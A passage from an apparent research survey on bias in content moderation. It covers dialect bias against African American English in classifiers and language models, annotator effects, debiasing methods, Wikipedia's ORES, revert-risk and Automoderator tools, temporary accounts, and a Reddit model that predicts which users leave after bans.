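A test based on names would have missed much of this bias. All 19 models in Törnberg's study rated people with typically Black names in short biographies slightly more hireable on average than those with typically white names, but rated writers less hireable, by an average of 30 percentage points, when the biography was in AAE. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* had earlier found a similar mismatch between language models' overt statements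 about African Americans and their judgments of AAE speakers. Paired tests of moderation systems therefore need to vary the dialect as well as the names of groups.

Two other studies are more encouraging. For *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson gave models a hate speech policy to apply to made-up posts that varied in slur use and author demographics. The larger models' decisions closely matched those of 1,854 people, although some biases remained. An earlier preprint, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that GPT-4o's decisions reflected norms about who may use a reclaimed slur. These experiments tested slurs, not AAE grammar, so they don't contradict Törnberg's results. They also gave the models a rule to apply, whereas Törnberg asked only whether a message was toxic.

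### Describing a post or applying a rule

People may label a post differently depending on whether they are asked if it breaks a rule or what it contains, even when the rule depends entirely on the contents. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using invented rules for four settings, including an online forum.

For the forum, one group of crowd workers read comments and marked which of three features, such as obscene language, each comment contained. The researchers counted a comment as a violation if the worker had marked any of the three. A different group read the forum's rule, which prohibited the same three features, and said whether each comment broke it. Twenty workers in each group judged each of 2,000 comments.

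The descriptive labels produced more violations than the rule-based ones in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for comments and between 15 and 20 points for photographs of meals and dogs. Models trained on descriptive labels also wrongly reported violations more often. In the forum setting, switching to rule-based labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels improved it by 2.1%. Results for comments varied between training runs, and the improvement was not significant in every test.

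The difference remained even when the first group was told that the question was whether the comments were "respectful". Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when finding a violation could harm somebody. Wording had a comparable effect in Sap and colleagues' study, where workers were much more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them.

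Balagopalan and colleagues did not test dialects, but descriptive labels could harm AAE speakers more than others if annotators unfamiliar with the dialect find more of their posts ambiguous. Suppose annotators are unsure about 30% of acceptable AAE posts and 10% of other acceptable posts. If they report an insult in 60% of these doubtful cases when asked whether the post contains one, they will mislabel 18% of acceptable AAE posts and 6% of the others. If they find a violation in only 40% of doubtful cases when asked whether the post breaks the rule, the figures fall to 12% and 4%. Both groups then have fewer posts mislabeled, but acceptable AAE posts are still three times as likely to be mislabeled as other acceptable posts.

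Moderation records have an advantage over crowd workers' descriptions as training labels because a moderator has usually decided whether a post broke a rule, which is the judgment a platform needs its classifier to predict. But a classifier trained on those decisions would also copy any unequal enforcement, so both sources of labels need checking.

### Who supplies the labels

Annotators' attitudes affect their ratings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The same annotators could therefore cause Black users to have harmless posts removed and also leave them exposed to abuse.

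Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed judgements by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person rated how toxic a comment was and said whether the site should remove it. Women were slightly more likely than men to want the same comments removed (33% against 30%). Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to want removal than white respondents, and Asian respondents were the most likely, at 39%.

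The researchers then simulated teams of 20 moderators with different demographics. For each comment, they randomly chose a team member who had rated it and followed that person's decision. They measured how much the average toxicity of the remaining comments fell, as rated by each group. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. The reduction for Black users was close to 30% when most moderators were Black. With four more realistic teams, including one that matched the US population, it was between 10.6% and 13.5%, the lowest of any racial group.

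Part of this pattern may be an artifact of the simulation. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the Black moderator who judged a comment was often the only Black person who had rated it. If the calculation included that moderator's own toxicity rating, Black moderators would seem to protect Black users especially well even if Black people shared no standards. Chen and Lee also ran simulations that estimated the decisions of people who had not rated a comment, which should reduce this problem. When five moderators decided by majority vote, Black respondents were still less protected than white ones until about 60% of the moderators were Black.

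Proportional representation among annotators may not be enough. If 14% of annotators are Black and five randomly chosen annotators label each post, 47% of posts will have no Black annotator and only about 2% will have a Black majority. A minority group whose standards differ from everyone else's will therefore lose most of the votes.

Chen and Lee measured how well readers were protected, without counting the harm to people whose acceptable posts are removed. A team that removed more comments could protect Black readers better and still wrongly remove more posts in AAE. Choosing moderators by demographics alone would not show a platform whether it was protecting Black readers better, wrongly removing more AAE posts, or both.

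Members of a group also disagree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked six Black annotators about 100 texts containing the n-word. Their answers agreed barely more than they would by chance (0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample was tiny and came from a professional network for Black people in AI, so it can't represent Black users in general. But it shows that recruiting Black annotators does not guarantee one correct label for each post. A platform could instead keep every annotator's answer and carefully review the posts they disagree on.

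Political diversity among crowd workers can help too. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023), Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues had teams of three crowd workers decide whether tweets were political. Methods of combining answers that took account of workers' different political views performed best. However, that task had expert answers to compare with, and people may find it harder to agree on whether a joke is offensive.

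### Training the bias out

Replacing labels is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to correct a classifier while keeping the labels it has. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) used adversarial training. In this method, one part of the model, the encoder, turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and another part uses those numbers to predict toxicity. An "adversary" tries to predict the tweet's dialect from the same numbers. Training adjusts the encoder and the toxicity predictor to make the following quantity as small as possible:

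toxicity error − λ × dialect error

At the same time, the adversary is trained to reduce the dialect error. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the dialect and less on predicting the labels. If the adversary can predict the dialect no better than chance, the classifier will flag both dialects at the same rate, which is demographic parity.

Other methods change the influence of particular training examples. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) gave some examples more weight than others. Filtering deletes examples, typically those a model can classify by a shortcut, such as spotting a single word. An ensemble combines several models. One version trains a simple model to use only the shortcut and a main model to learn what the shortcut can't explain, then discards the simple model.

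*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) tested debiasing methods developed for other language tasks and found that they had limited success in reducing bias linked to particular words or to dialect. Correcting the labels worked better, even though the study relabelled the data automatically rather than collecting new human judgements. One way to relabel automatically is to have a language model rewrite an AAE tweet in standard English, then give the original tweet the label that the rewritten version receives. The label can be wrong if the rewriting changes the tweet's meaning.

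Methods that only weaken the link between dialect and toxicity are limited because they don't identify which labels are wrong. Suppose a training set has 1,000 AAE tweets and 1,000 non-AAE tweets, and 100 in each group are abusive. Annotators label all the abusive tweets correctly but also mark 180 acceptable AAE tweets and 40 acceptable non-AAE tweets as abusive. The table compares three classifiers, all of which catch every abusive tweet. The second flags as many tweets as the first, but divides them equally between the two groups. The third learns from the labels after reviewers have corrected 120 of the 180 mistakes on AAE tweets.

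| Classifier | Acceptable AAE tweets flagged | Other acceptable tweets flagged | Accuracy by the original labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the labels | 180 (20%) | 40 (4.4%) | 100% | 89% |
| Ignores dialect | 110 (12.2%) | 110 (12.2%) | 93% | 89% |
| Learns from corrected labels | 60 (6.7%) | 40 (4.4%) | 94% | 95% |

Ignoring dialect equalises the false positive rates, but it only moves 70 of the mistakes from one group to the other, and the classifier still wrongly flags 220 tweets. Correcting the labels more than halves the number of mistakes. But a developer who tested accuracy against the original labels would think both changes had made the classifier worse. Reported losses of accuracy can therefore be misleading unless the test labels are more reliable than the training labels.

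Developers could instead make the classifier less likely to flag AAE, but it might then miss real abuse in the same dialect. Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongful flags and missed abuse often both occur because systems judge a message's form rather than its function. Someone can use the same slur to greet a friend or to threaten a stranger, so lowering the score for every use would reduce wrongful flags but also weaken protection from abuse.

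Another kind of ensemble sends tweets that seem to be in AAE to a separate classifier trained for that dialect. That classifier could learn distinctions that a general one misses, but it would still need reliable labels. The platform would also have to infer each writer's dialect and would make mistakes about people who switch between dialects.

### From posts to accounts

As with strikes on Meta's platforms, a small difference in error rates can matter a lot when a platform judges whole accounts. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 3% of acceptable posts in AAE and 2% in standard English, and the platform marks an account as high-risk if the classifier flags more than 2.5% of its posts. The table shows how often this happens to people who never break a rule, assuming each person writes in only one dialect and the errors are independent.

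| Posts on the account | AAE writers marked high-risk | Standard English writers marked high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34% | 19% |
| 400 | 66% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 5% |

With 40 posts, luck still has a large effect on a person's rate of flagged posts. With 2,000, that rate is usually close to the classifier's error rate for their dialect. More data normally makes an account-level prediction more reliable, but here it makes the prediction more unfair, because averaging over more posts reduces only the random errors.

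Raising the cut-off would reduce the number of writers marked high-risk, but it would not make the system fair. If the platform marked only accounts with more than 3.5% of their posts flagged, about 9% of AAE writers with 2,000 posts would still be marked high-risk, compared with almost none of the standard English writers. This gap would remain even though the classifier's error rates for the two groups differ by only one percentage point.

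Error rates vary within a group. The 3% average for AAE could come from a tenth of the writers having 12% of their posts wrongly flagged, perhaps because they use reclaimed words every day, while the rest have the same 2% rate as non-AAE writers. With 2,000 posts each and the original cut-off, the platform would then mark about 15% of AAE writers as high-risk instead of 90%. But it would still mark nearly everyone in the heavily flagged tenth, and collecting more of their posts would make it more confident in the mistake.

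## Wikipedia: how newcomers and unregistered editors are treated

Wikipedia publishes much of the evidence that researchers lacked in the earlier cases. Volunteers write and moderate the encyclopedia, and anyone can edit most pages without an account. A page's history normally keeps the text of every edit, including those later removed, and shows who removed them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, also publishes the code of the models that help volunteers find bad edits. Outsiders can therefore test how moderators treat different groups and follow the Foundation's attempts to reduce bias.

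### Reverts and overprofiling

The usual sanction on Wikipedia is a revert, which undoes an edit by restoring the page to an earlier version. Ordinary editors make most reverts. About 12,000 people on English Wikipedia reverted at least one edit by a logged-out user in January 2026, according to Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's site for planning technical work.

Only administrators can block someone from editing, and English Wikipedia has slightly more than 800 of them. For *The block log* (2025), Ryan McGrady analysed all 20 million blocks on English Wikipedia over two decades. He writes in *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (Techdirt) that administrators increasingly give general reasons such as "disruption", partly because they can pick that reason from a list. Newcomers may therefore be unable to learn what they did wrong from the log, even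 though it is public.

Patrollers, the volunteers who check recent edits, can't read everything, so they look for clues about who is likely to cause trouble. One guide to Wikipedia advises them to "consider the source". Until 2025, an unregistered editor's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, appeared in place of a username. Registered editors can create a profile, called a user page. Until they do, their name appears in red instead of blue, so a red name often means that the editor is new.

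Being new or unregistered is a useful clue because such editors do break the rules more often on average. But patrollers who rely on it too much will wrongly suspect some well-meaning newcomers and miss bad edits by established editors. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, call this "overprofiling", drawing on work by the philosopher Paul de Laat. Wikipedia can lose contributors as a result, since newcomers whose edits are reverted are less likely to continue. Earlier research on other wikis found that requiring accounts reduced good contributions as well as bad ones.

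### Edits on either side of a threshold

TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could reduce overprofiling by drawing patrollers' attention to damage from all kinds of editors. They studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning system called ORES scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging. A tool called RCFilters then flagged edits that scored above certain thresholds: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". Patrollers saw the flag next to the editor's name and decided for themselves whether to revert the edit.

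Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so comparing the two groups as a whole would not isolate the effect of the flag. The researchers instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off. Suppose the yellow threshold is 0.30. An edit scoring 0.301 gets a flag and one scoring 0.299 does not, although the two are almost equally likely to be damaging. If patrollers revert many more edits just above the threshold than just below it, the flag is the likely cause.

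The researchers used edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold and fitted this model:

log odds of a revert = a + b(s − c) + τF + d(s − c)F

Here s is the edit's score, c is the threshold, and F is 1 if the edit is flagged and 0 otherwise. The value of a differs between language editions. The terms with b and d allow reverts to become gradually more common as the score rises, with a different slope on each side of the threshold. The remaining sudden jump at the threshold is τ. For the yellow flag τ was 1.23, so the flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.4.

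The design requires that editors can't adjust their edits to score just below a threshold, which seems a safe assumption because few vandals would take the trouble. It also requires that only the flag changes at the threshold, which is doubtful for the red flag because some editions had bots that reverted edits above the same score.

### Registration and user pages

The table gives the estimated share of edits that patrollers reverted on English Wikipedia, just below and just above each threshold.

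| Flag | Editors | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Among unflagged edits with similar scores near the orange threshold, patrollers were about twice as likely to revert those by unregistered editors as those by registered ones. The flag reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 6. In a blog post about the study, TeBlunthuis explains that patrollers were already watching unregistered editors, so the flags mostly revealed damage by registered ones. The red flag had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors, but far fewer edits scored near the red threshold.

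The yellow flag had the opposite effect when registered editors were compared by whether they had a user page, widening the gap from 1.6 percentage points to 10.7. The paper's abstract says that flags especially increased reverts of "established editors", which fits the comparison by registration but not this one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that editors without a user page may not have been overprofiled before flagging, or that flags replace some clues and reinforce others. A patroller who sees a flag beside a red name may take both as signs of vandalism, but may dismiss a flag beside a familiar blue name as a false alarm.

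The narrower gap between registered and unregistered editors is also a limited kind of fairness, because both groups had more of their edits reverted. The gap narrowed only because the revert rate rose more for registered editors. Unregistered editors made 87% of the edits that scored near the orange threshold. If 1,000 edits just above the threshold had that mix, the flag would cause about 144 extra reverts for unregistered editors and 39 for registered ones.

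TeBlunthuis and colleagues also found that ORES overestimated how often unregistered editors' edits were damaging. If patrollers reverted registered and unregistered editors equally often at the same score, they would still be removing better edits from unregistered editors. The researchers could not measure whether the gap across all edits had changed since the tool arrived, because revert rates varied too much over time. The study gives good evidence that flags made patrollers rely less on registration when judging edits near the two lower thresholds, but it can't show that Wikipedia as a whole became fairer to unregistered editors.

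### When somebody undoes the revert

A higher revert rate could mean that patrollers were catching more damage or making more mistakes. To distinguish the two, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted "controversial" reverts, meaning those that a third person later undid. They excluded reverts that the original editor undid, since people often defend their own work. Between 3% and 4% of the reverts near each threshold were controversial.

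For unregistered editors on English Wikipedia, the orange flag reduced the share of reverts that were controversial from 3.08% to 2.81%, and the red flag from 3.33% to 2.92%. The yellow flag had no clear effect. The researchers also found no effect for registered editors without user pages and could not tell whether flags helped one group more than another.

They interpret the decrease as evidence that flags lowered the false positive rate, but their own figures suggest that flags raised it. Out of 1,000 unregistered edits just below the orange threshold, patrollers would revert 335, and other people would undo about 10 of those reverts. Just above the threshold, patrollers would revert 502, and other people would undo about 14. Reverts above the threshold were slightly more likely to be justified, but patrollers made so many more that the number of apparent mistakes rose. Edits just above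 and just below the threshold are of nearly the same quality, so an acceptable edit was probably more likely to be reverted if it was flagged.

Counts of undone reverts also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed or cared enough to correct. Like counts of successful appeals, they are closer to a minimum than to a full count, and the shortfall may differ between groups. Suppose other people undo 40% of the wrongful reverts of registered editors but only 10% of those of unregistered editors. If 3% of reverts are undone in each group, then 7.5% of the reverts of registered editors were wrongful, compared with 30% for unregistered editors. Some undone reverts may also have been correct, because the person who undid them can be wrong.

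### Large and small Wikipedias

In *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, Wang and Zhu (2022) applied the same design to 4 million edits on 17 of these language editions and found much smaller effects. The red flag raised the share of edits reverted by about 3 percentage points, compared with more than 7 in the earlier study, and the yellow flag had almost no overall effect.

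It is not clear why the results differ so much, but one possible reason is that the thresholds changed over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues worked out which thresholds applied when each edit was made, whereas Wang and Zhu describe thresholds that vary only between editions. Using an outdated threshold would mix flagged and unflagged edits on the same side of it and hide part of the jump.

Wang and Zhu also found that the effect depended on how busy a Wikipedia was. In small editions the yellow flags had the most effect, and in large ones the red flags did, perhaps because patrollers on large sites have time only for the worst damage. The next table shows how much a yellow flag multiplied the odds of a revert, with 1 meaning no effect.

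| New edits per month | Unregistered editors | Registered editors |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 (7 editions) | 1.30 | 2.59 |
| 100,000 to 500,000 (6 editions) | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Over 500,000 (4 editions) | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In small editions, the flag narrowed the gap between the groups, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues would expect. In medium-sized editions, it widened the gap, but only because registered editors appeared to have fewer edits reverted when they had a flag. It is not obvious how a warning flag would protect an edit, so that result may come from a poor fit between the model and the data. In large editions, the flag made no detectable difference to the gap.

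### A model that predicts reverts

The Foundation also tried to reduce the bias in the scores themselves. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, describe a replacement for ORES that covers 47 languages. They trained it on up to 8.6 million edits from the first half of 2022 and tested it on about a million from the following week. They labelled each edit by whether somebody had reverted it.

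The system first uses language models to estimate the risk of a revert from the page title and the text that the editor inserted, removed or changed. A second model, made of many decision trees, combines those estimates with the size of the edit, the kinds of content it changed and the language. Some versions also use information about the editor, including whether the person has an account. Account status alone predicts reverts fairly well, since patrollers reverted 28% of unregistered editors' edits in the training period but only 8% of edits overall.

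To measure bias, the researchers calculated a disparate impact ratio:

P(Ŷ = 1 | unregistered) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 | registered)

Ŷ = 1 means that the model predicts a revert. In the test data, patrollers had reverted unregistered editors 7.93 times as often as registered ones, and the researchers considered a model less biased the closer its ratio was to 7.93. They did not aim for demographic parity, which would give a ratio of 1.

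The table compares ORES with three versions of the new model. AUC again measures ranking, in this case how well each model ranks reverted edits above surviving ones. Precision is the share of flagged edits that patrollers had reverted, with the cut-off set to catch 75% of all reverted edits.

| Model | Ratio | AUC, all edits | Precision, all edits | AUC, unregistered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 20.02 | 0.84 | 22% | 0.70 |
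| New model with editor information | 9.54 | 0.88 | 28% | 0.79 |
| New model without editor information | 3.08 | 0.84 | 20% | 0.78 |
| New model trained only on unregistered editors' edits | 2.06 | 0.79 | 15% | 0.80 |

Trokhymovych and colleagues chose the version with editor information, which was more accurate than ORES and had a much lower ratio. Between the new versions, however, there was a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Patrollers using the version without editor information would have to check 40% more edits than with the chosen version to find 75% of reverts. But that version still ranked edits as well as ORES did, and it ranked unregistered editors' edits almost as well as the chosen version did.

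Despite its lower ratio, the chosen model appears to flag more of the unreverted edits by unregistered editors than ORES does. The researchers tested the models on a sample of unregistered editors' edits, half of which patrollers had reverted. With a cut-off of 0.5, the chosen model classified 55% of them correctly, compared with 50% for a rule that flags every edit. That result and the F1 score, the other published accuracy measure, together imply that the model flagged between 80% and 90% of the edits that nobody had reverted. The equivalent figure for ORES is about 60%. If the researchers used the same cut-off to calculate the ratio, the ratio fell because the new model also flagged many more edits by registered editors.

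Communities can choose a stricter cut-off so that the model flags fewer edits. This would also change the ratio, so a community that wants to know how the model treats unregistered editors would have to recalculate the ratio at its own cut-off.

### Is a revert a sound label?

The target of 7.93 depends on the assumption that patrollers reverted the right edits, which research on overprofiling calls into question. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 edits from each group.

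| | Unregistered | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits | 200 | 50 |
| Damaging edits that patrollers revert | 180 | 30 |
| Acceptable edits that patrollers revert | 100 | 5 |
| All reverts | 280 | 35 |

Unregistered editors make four times as many damaging edits as registered editors, but patrollers revert them eight times as often. By the researchers' measure, a model that flags unregistered editors eight times as often would have no bias. A model that flagged every damaging edit and nothing else would flag them only four times as often, so it would appear biased in their favour. It would also appear less accurate, because it would disagree with the patrollers whenever they were wrong. Some of the accuracy that the real model gains from information about editors could likewise come from predicting whom patrollers distrust.

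Editors also revert edits that aren't vandalism. According to *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, a draft description of a related Wikimedia model, the model is meant to find edits that others might revert, whether or not the editor acted in good faith. A newcomer's edit that adds a true fact without a source may therefore get a high score. That is reasonable if patrollers only use the score to decide which edits to read, since they can then add the source or explain the rule, but a high score is a poor reason to remove the edit automatically.

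Trokhymovych and colleagues tried to clean the labels. In an "edit war", people repeatedly revert each other, so a revert that removes vandalism may itself be reverted. The researchers deleted reverts that the next edit had undone, so that the model would not learn to treat them as damage. As they describe it, though, this step deletes the mistaken revert but not the edit that it reverted. If a patroller wrongly reverts a newcomer and somebody else restores the newcomer's work, that work may stay in the training data labelled "reverted". The undone reverts that TeBlunthuis and colleagues used as evidence of unfairness could help correct such labels.

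For ORES, by contrast, volunteers labelled edits as damaging or not damaging without seeing who had made them, which guards against overprofiling. But its developers also added edits by established editors and assumed that these were not damaging. Any damage in those edits would have entered the training data as good work, and the blind labelling could not have corrected this because it didn't cover them.

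A better test would be a blind review of random samples of reverted and surviving edits from each group, as suggested for other platforms. On Wikipedia, outsiders could run this review.

*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes a vandalism model for Wikidata, a database of facts that the Wikimedia Foundation also runs. The model's developers found it more accurate and fairer than the one in use. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, they also tested it on edits that experts had labelled. Those labels are better evidence than reverts, provided the experts could not see who made each edit.

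### Automatic reverts

Automoderator, a tool from the Foundation, now reverts any edit whose revert-risk score is above a threshold that the community sets. Each Wikipedia decides whether to use it, and editors can report mistaken reverts. As of September 2024, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, it used a "language-agnostic" model, which can score edits in any language, and developers were considering switching to the multilingual model of Trokhymovych and colleagues. Automoderator has replaced at least one older anti-vandalism bot, also according to Phabricator.

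With RCFilters, a patroller could look at a flagged edit and leave it alone. Automoderator acts without that check, so bias in the score leads directly to reverts. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate the impact of temporary accounts on automoderator*, a contributor wrote that the language-agnostic model was known to be biased against unregistered editors and that the multilingual model was an attempt to fix this. But the multilingual model's ratio showed that it still flagged unregistered editors more disproportionately than patrollers reverted them.

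A strict threshold should reduce the number of wrongful reverts, but it may concentrate them on one group. Near the red threshold in the ORES study, unregistered editors made 94% of the edits. Communities can also exempt accounts with certain user rights from Automoderator's checks. This protects trusted editors from wrongful reverts, but it also leaves any similar damage they do unchecked. If developers later train a model on Automoderator's reverts, they could create the kind of feedback loop described earlier.

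Automoderator's thresholds offer another way to test for bias. People still decide whether to revert edits that score just below the threshold. Suppose blind reviewers examined these edits and found that 90% of those by registered editors were damaging, but only 60% of those by unregistered editors. The same score would then be weaker evidence against unregistered editors, and the tool would be removing more of their acceptable work. Because this test uses only edits close to the threshold, it avoids the infra-marginality problem that affects comparisons of all sanctioned users.

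The Foundation also plans to let patrollers filter recent edits by revert risk, according to *CRS*, a Wikimedia Phabricator page on the proposed rollout. The newer scores would then appear in the interface that TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied. Both revert-risk models now score edits on some of the same Wikipedias, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, so researchers could compare how each model treats the same newcomers.

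### Temporary accounts

In November 2025, English Wikipedia stopped showing the IP addresses of people who edit without logging in. They now get a temporary account with a name such as "~2025-01234-78" (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*, in Wikipedia's community newspaper). More than a thousand other Wikimedia sites had already made the change.

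Replacing IP addresses with temporary account names protects unregistered editors' privacy, since an IP address can reveal roughly where someone is. It does much less to prevent overprofiling, because the name still shows that the person has not registered. Administrators and some other trusted users can still see the address. Revised rules let the software reveal addresses automatically during investigations, but forbid administrators from publicly linking an address to a temporary account when they explain a block, according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*.

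The models also continue to treat these editors as unregistered. A temporary account has an age and an edit count, which IP addresses in the training data did not have. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *RevertRisk model readiness for temporary accounts*, the developers decided to overwrite this information until they had enough data to retrain the models. This avoids unpredictable scores for a kind of user missing from the training data, but it also means that 50 good edits from a temporary account do not count in the editor's favor.

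The Foundation compared 18 large sites in the 30 days before and after they introduced temporary accounts in June 2025, and used the same periods in earlier years to allow for seasonal changes. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Request] Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots*, patrollers reverted about the same share of logged-out users' edits as before, and the total number of blocks did not change significantly. The share of blocks placed on IP addresses fell from 46.3% to 20.4%, compared with a fall from 37.8% to 32.6% over the same months of 2024.

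The steady revert rate suggests that temporary accounts did not make patrollers noticeably harsher or more lenient in the first month. It doesn't show whether patrollers treated logged-out users fairly before or after the change, because the analysts did not compare edits of similar quality. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* likewise found fewer blocks on IP addresses and no significant change in total blocks on English and Spanish Wikipedia and two other large sites. Its results cover edits, registrations and blocks, but not reverts.

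Comparisons over time will become harder as the makeup of the groups changes. In an experiment that began in March 2026, the Foundation showed logged-out users on mobile phones a message that more clearly encouraged them to register. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, account creation rose by 27% and the number of new temporary accounts fell by 16%. The Foundation plans to use the message on all its sites. If 200 of every 1,000 logged-out editors were vandals, and the message persuaded 160 of the other 800 to register, vandals would make up 24% of the remaining logged-out editors instead of 20%. Patrollers would then probably revert a larger share of that group's edits, even if they judged each edit as before.

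## Predicting who leaves Reddit and who is blocked on Bluesky

The Wikipedia models score single edits and learn from patrollers' decisions. Other models score whole accounts and learn from what ordinary users do. One predicts whether a person will leave Reddit after it bans a community they belong to. Another estimates how heavily other Bluesky users block an account.

### The Reddit departure model

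Tessa and colleagues studied users of 15 of the subreddits that Reddit banned in June 2020 for toxic and hateful speech, including r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum. They judged whether each of the 16,540 users had left Reddit from the user's comments elsewhere on the site in the seven months after the ban. Under their strict definition, users had left if they wrote nothing in that time, and 14.9% met it. A looser definition also included users who kept commenting for up to four months before falling silent, and 26.9% met it.

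The model's inputs, or features, are 142 numbers calculated from comments written before the ban. Thirty describe activity, such as whether the person commented more or less often over time. Another 40 are toxicity and sentiment scores produced by software, 36 describe writing style, and 36 describe the person's relations with other users and communities.

Tessa and colleagues set aside a fifth of the users for testing and trained seven types of model on the rest. The best was gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the trees before it. Under the strict definition, its micro F1 score was 0.914. Micro F1 is the same as accuracy when every user gets one of two labels. Predicting that nobody leaves would score 0.851, so the model reduced the share of wrong predictions from 14.9% to 8.6%. The researchers compared their models with five simple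 alternatives, but not with the rule that nobody leaves.

The results for the people who left are weaker. Of those the model expected to leave, 66% did (its precision), and it caught 74% of all leavers (its recall). The F1 score for leavers combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 0.695, which falls to 0.590 under the looser definition of leaving. Even these figures may be optimistic. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on part of the training data and tests it on the rest. Under the strict definition, it gave 95% intervals of 0.40 to 0.61 for the leavers' F1 and 0.72 to 0.89 for accuracy. The test scores for both measures are above these ranges, perhaps because the users set aside for testing happened to be easy to predict.

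*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) predicted which Wikipedia editors would leave during their first temporary block, with 66.2% accuracy. This older model is much better than that figure suggests, because the test set had equal numbers of leavers and stayers and guessing would have scored 50%. The model made about a third fewer mistakes than guessing, while the Reddit model made about 40% fewer than predicting that nobody leaves.

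### Uneven accuracy

Tessa and colleagues also divided users into five equal groups by how much they had commented before the ban, and trained a separate model for each group. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy, F1 scores and numbers of leavers.

| Comments before the ban | Left Reddit | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of "nobody leaves" | Leavers caught | Stayers wrongly flagged |
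|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 55 | 24% | 77% | 76% | 58% | 17% |
| 56 to 156 | 14% | 87% | 86% | 16% | 1% |
| 157 to 334 | 13% | 94% | 87% | 64% | 1% |
| 335 to 731 | 12% | 93% | 88% | 79% | 5% |
| Over 731 | 11% | 59% | 89% | 95% | 45% |

For the most active users, the leavers' F1 was only 0.335, and the model was wrong about four people in ten, whereas predicting that everyone would stay would have been wrong about one in ten. Each of these models was trained on only about 2,600 users, so a single model trained on everybody might spread its errors more evenly across activity levels, but the paper does not break down the main model's results by activity.

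A platform considering a ban needs predictions about a community it has not banned before. To imitate this, the researchers tested the model on each of the 15 communities after training it on the other 14. The F1 score for predicting leavers ranged from 0 to 0.846, with both extremes coming from small communities. The 0.846 is based on about 13 leavers, and the two communities that scored 0 had 144 and 10 users. The results for the five largest communities are more informative. The table gives recall as published, and the other percentages are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

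| Community left out of training | Users | Left Reddit | Leavers caught | Stayers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | 8,471 | 9% | 86% | 68% |
| r/The_Donald | 3,539 | 24% | 51% | 4% |
| r/ConsumeProduct | 1,098 | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| r/DarkHumorAndMemes | 929 | 12% | 63% | 3% |
| r/GenderCritical | 918 | 33% | 69% | 28% |

The model wrongly predicted that about 5,300 of the 7,700 r/ChapoTrapHouse users who stayed on Reddit would leave. The false positive rate for this left-wing community was about 17 times that for the right-wing r/The_Donald, so the model was far from satisfying equalised odds.

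Part of the reason may be that r/ChapoTrapHouse supplied about half of the users. Without it, the training data were much smaller, and roughly 21% of the users in them had left, which would make a model predict more departures. But the model flagged 70% of r/ChapoTrapHouse's users, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Tessa and colleagues call the loss of performance on unseen communities moderate, because average accuracy fell from 0.914 to 0.777. That average counts a community of 10 people as much as one of 8,471. Weighting each community by its number of users gives an accuracy of about 0.58.

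### What counts as leaving

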